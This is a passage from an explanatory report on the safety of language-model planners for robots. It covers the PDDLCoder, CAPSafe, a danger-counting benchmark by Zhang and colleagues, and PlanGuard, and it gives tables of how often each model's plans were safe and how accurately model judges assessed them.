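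| the planning model | the facts, preconditions and effects it chose | yes, but only as that model describes the world |
| the plan | the list of steps | only with a simulator or a separate model |

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested the second use. Its system starts from a plain-language description that gives the objects, the starting state, the goal and the names of the actions, but not the actions' preconditions or effects. A language model writes both PDDL files and can then use several tools. One checks the syntax, another runs a planner on the files, and a third asks a language model whether the resulting plan makes sense. This reviewing model reads the description and the plan but not the PDDL, so that it judges the plan by the task. The system can use its tools up to 50 times.

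With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder produced working plans for 95 of 106 test problems, or 89.6%. The same language model solved 74.5% when it wrote plans directly, and the best earlier method for writing planning models solved 45.3%. Laule and colleagues ran each method only once. Results varied greatly with the language model, with five others solving between 0 and 65 of the problems.

Older scores were much lower. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), the best model, LLaMA-3.1-405B, wrote a task file equivalent to the correct one about 32% of the time. That study used a different measure, so we can't tell from the two results exactly how much language models have improved.

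In one of Laule and colleagues' test domains, a robot arm has to move coloured rings between pegs and can't take a ring that has another on top of it. The description doesn't state this rule, and language models often left it out of their models of the task. The planner then found plans that pulled rings out from underneath others, which were valid in the faulty model but impossible in the real task. The system solved 93.3% of these problems with the reviewer and 40% without it.

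A missing moral fact would be harder to detect. A simulator reveals the arm's mistake because the plan fails when the arm tries to take a covered ring, but the hospital robot still delivers the medicine if it wakes a ward. Laule and colleagues measured only whether plans worked, so a planning model that ignored sleeping patients would have received full marks.

### When a language model writes the plan

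To run a counterfactual test, a program needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes. If a language model writes only "enter the ward, enter the patient's room, hand over the medicine", the program cannot remove the first step and work out what would happen next. It therefore cannot run the tests for harm and for means, although it could still look for actions on a forbidden list.

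One solution is to supply a simulator. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) built a text-based simulator of household tasks that stores the preconditions and effects of every action, then used it to run each plan from beginning to end and record any hazards. The simulator could in principle rerun a plan with some actions removed, but the paper didn't test this.

Another solution is to have a language model write a planning model from the task description, as in PDDLCoder, and test the plan against it. If the same language model writes both the plan and the planning model, they may share omissions. One could also ask a language model directly what would have happened without a certain step, but the answer would be a prediction and could be wrong.

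All of these solutions depend on a modeller. The simulator by Farag and colleagues covers 41 causes of hazards. They compiled the list from safety practice, earlier research and suggestions by language models, and they acknowledge that it may miss rare causes.

### How often are the plans dangerous?

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 language models as planners for robots. Each model received a task in PDDL, including facts such as "child near table", but not the rules that define what is dangerous. A checking program applied those hidden rules by keeping a count of dangers, d, which starts at 0:

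- dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ, if the plan's ith action is dangerous under certain conditions and those conditions hold (δ is the amount of danger it adds);
- dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A plan was safe if it reached the goal with d still at 0. Any harm stays in the count permanently, and the program never checks whether that harm would have happened anyway.

The main results cover 1,044 tasks chosen because they were difficult for a panel of seven models. The models date from November 2025 or earlier. The table shows four of the five that planned best.

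| Model | Tasks with a working plan | Share of working plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71–72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 90% | 48.2% |

A model that nearly always reaches the goal can therefore still produce a dangerous plan about half the time. To find out whether weaker planners were also worse at avoiding danger, Zhang and colleagues needed a way to judge plans that didn't work. Their program made each action's preconditions true just before the action, so that every step could go ahead, and then checked whether the plan had triggered a danger. (The counterfactual test for harm does the opposite and skips an action whose preconditions fail.)

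By this measure, the 18 open-source models avoided danger in 38–57% of tasks, although they produced working plans in anywhere from 0.4% to 99.3%. Llama-3.1-405B is more than 100 times the size of Llama-3.2-3B. Between the two, working plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5% of tasks, but danger avoidance rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. Only GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did much better at avoiding danger, scoring 71–81%.

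Breaches of privacy and social norms were harder for the models to recognise than physical dangers. Tasks involving such breaches made up 18.4% of those on which the models were most often safe, but 40.0% of those on which they were least often safe, even though the plans for these tasks tend to be shorter. In one case, a delivery robot interrupted a church service when it could have waited. Such failures are closer to the concerns of ethical planning than a burn or a spill, and they suggest that a language model's plans don't reliably reflect its general knowledge of human life.

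The percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because the tasks were difficult by design and any triggered danger counted as a failure, even adding salt to a dish without first checking how salty it was. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the tasks and the danger rules. Human reviewers then rejected 32.6% of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks, including 55.1% of those based on social norms. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, however, adding irrelevant actions to the description reduced the share of safe plans by 18.6 percentage points on average, so some models might perform worse in a cluttered real setting.

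Farag and colleagues tested nine language models on longer plans. The 243 household tasks took about 22 steps on average, in scenes with about 12 potential hazards. For example, a robot heating a potato in a microwave might have to remove a metal spoon first, choose a potato that hasn't expired, and close the fridge afterwards. In a separate test, the models judged whether single actions were safe.

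| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Tasks completed safely, plain prompt | Tasks completed safely, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 15.6% | 30.6% |

Qwen3-32B was the best judge of single actions. But even with examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and an instruction to review the plan before submitting it, only about half of its plans were free of hazards, and many of those didn't complete the task.

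The help made a large difference, but the guidelines summarised the hazards in the test. A hospital couldn't write such guidelines for harms that nobody had foreseen. For GPT-5-mini, reviewing the plan raised the share of hazard-free plans from 60.9% to 70.0% but reduced the share that reached the goal from 79.8% to 60.9%.

Language models also wrote something close to a moral valuation for this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rated the severity of every hazard from 1 to 10, and Farag and colleagues averaged the ratings. Three people from their own organisation then compared 30 pairs of hazards, and the majority agreed with the models' order in 28. This result is encouraging for household accidents, where most people would agree that a fire is worse than a dirty plate, but it provides little evidence about whether language models could set the value of a patient's privacy.

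### Can a language model judge a plan?

If a language model's plan comes without a planning model, another language model could review it. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,992 plans for robots, half safe and half unsafe, with expert-reviewed labels. The reviewing model received a picture of the scene, the instruction and the complete plan. The first column of figures gives the reported accuracy, and the other two give estimates calculated from the reported scores.

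| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe plans missed | Safe plans wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | about 32% | about 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.5% | about 14% | about 27% |
| PlanGuard-2B | 87.2% | about 12% | about 13% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-5.5 marked nearly a third of the unsafe plans as safe, while Claude Opus 4.6 often marked safe plans as unsafe, which would make a nurse reconsider them unnecessarily. PlanGuard-2B, a much smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained for this task, did better than both, though it had the advantage of training on similar plans.

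All three judged only physical risk, so the results don't show whether they would detect a lie or a breach of privacy. PlanGuard can give a reason for its verdict, but without a planning model, a program can't confirm that reason by rerunning the plan.

Chen and colleagues also built a harder test of 100 plans, in which the unsafe plans contained only steps that seemed safe on their own. One such plan might be to turn on a burner and then put napkins next to the stove. PlanGuard-2B classified 56% of the plans correctly when it judged each step separately and 67% when it judged each plan as a whole. Guessing would achieve 50%.
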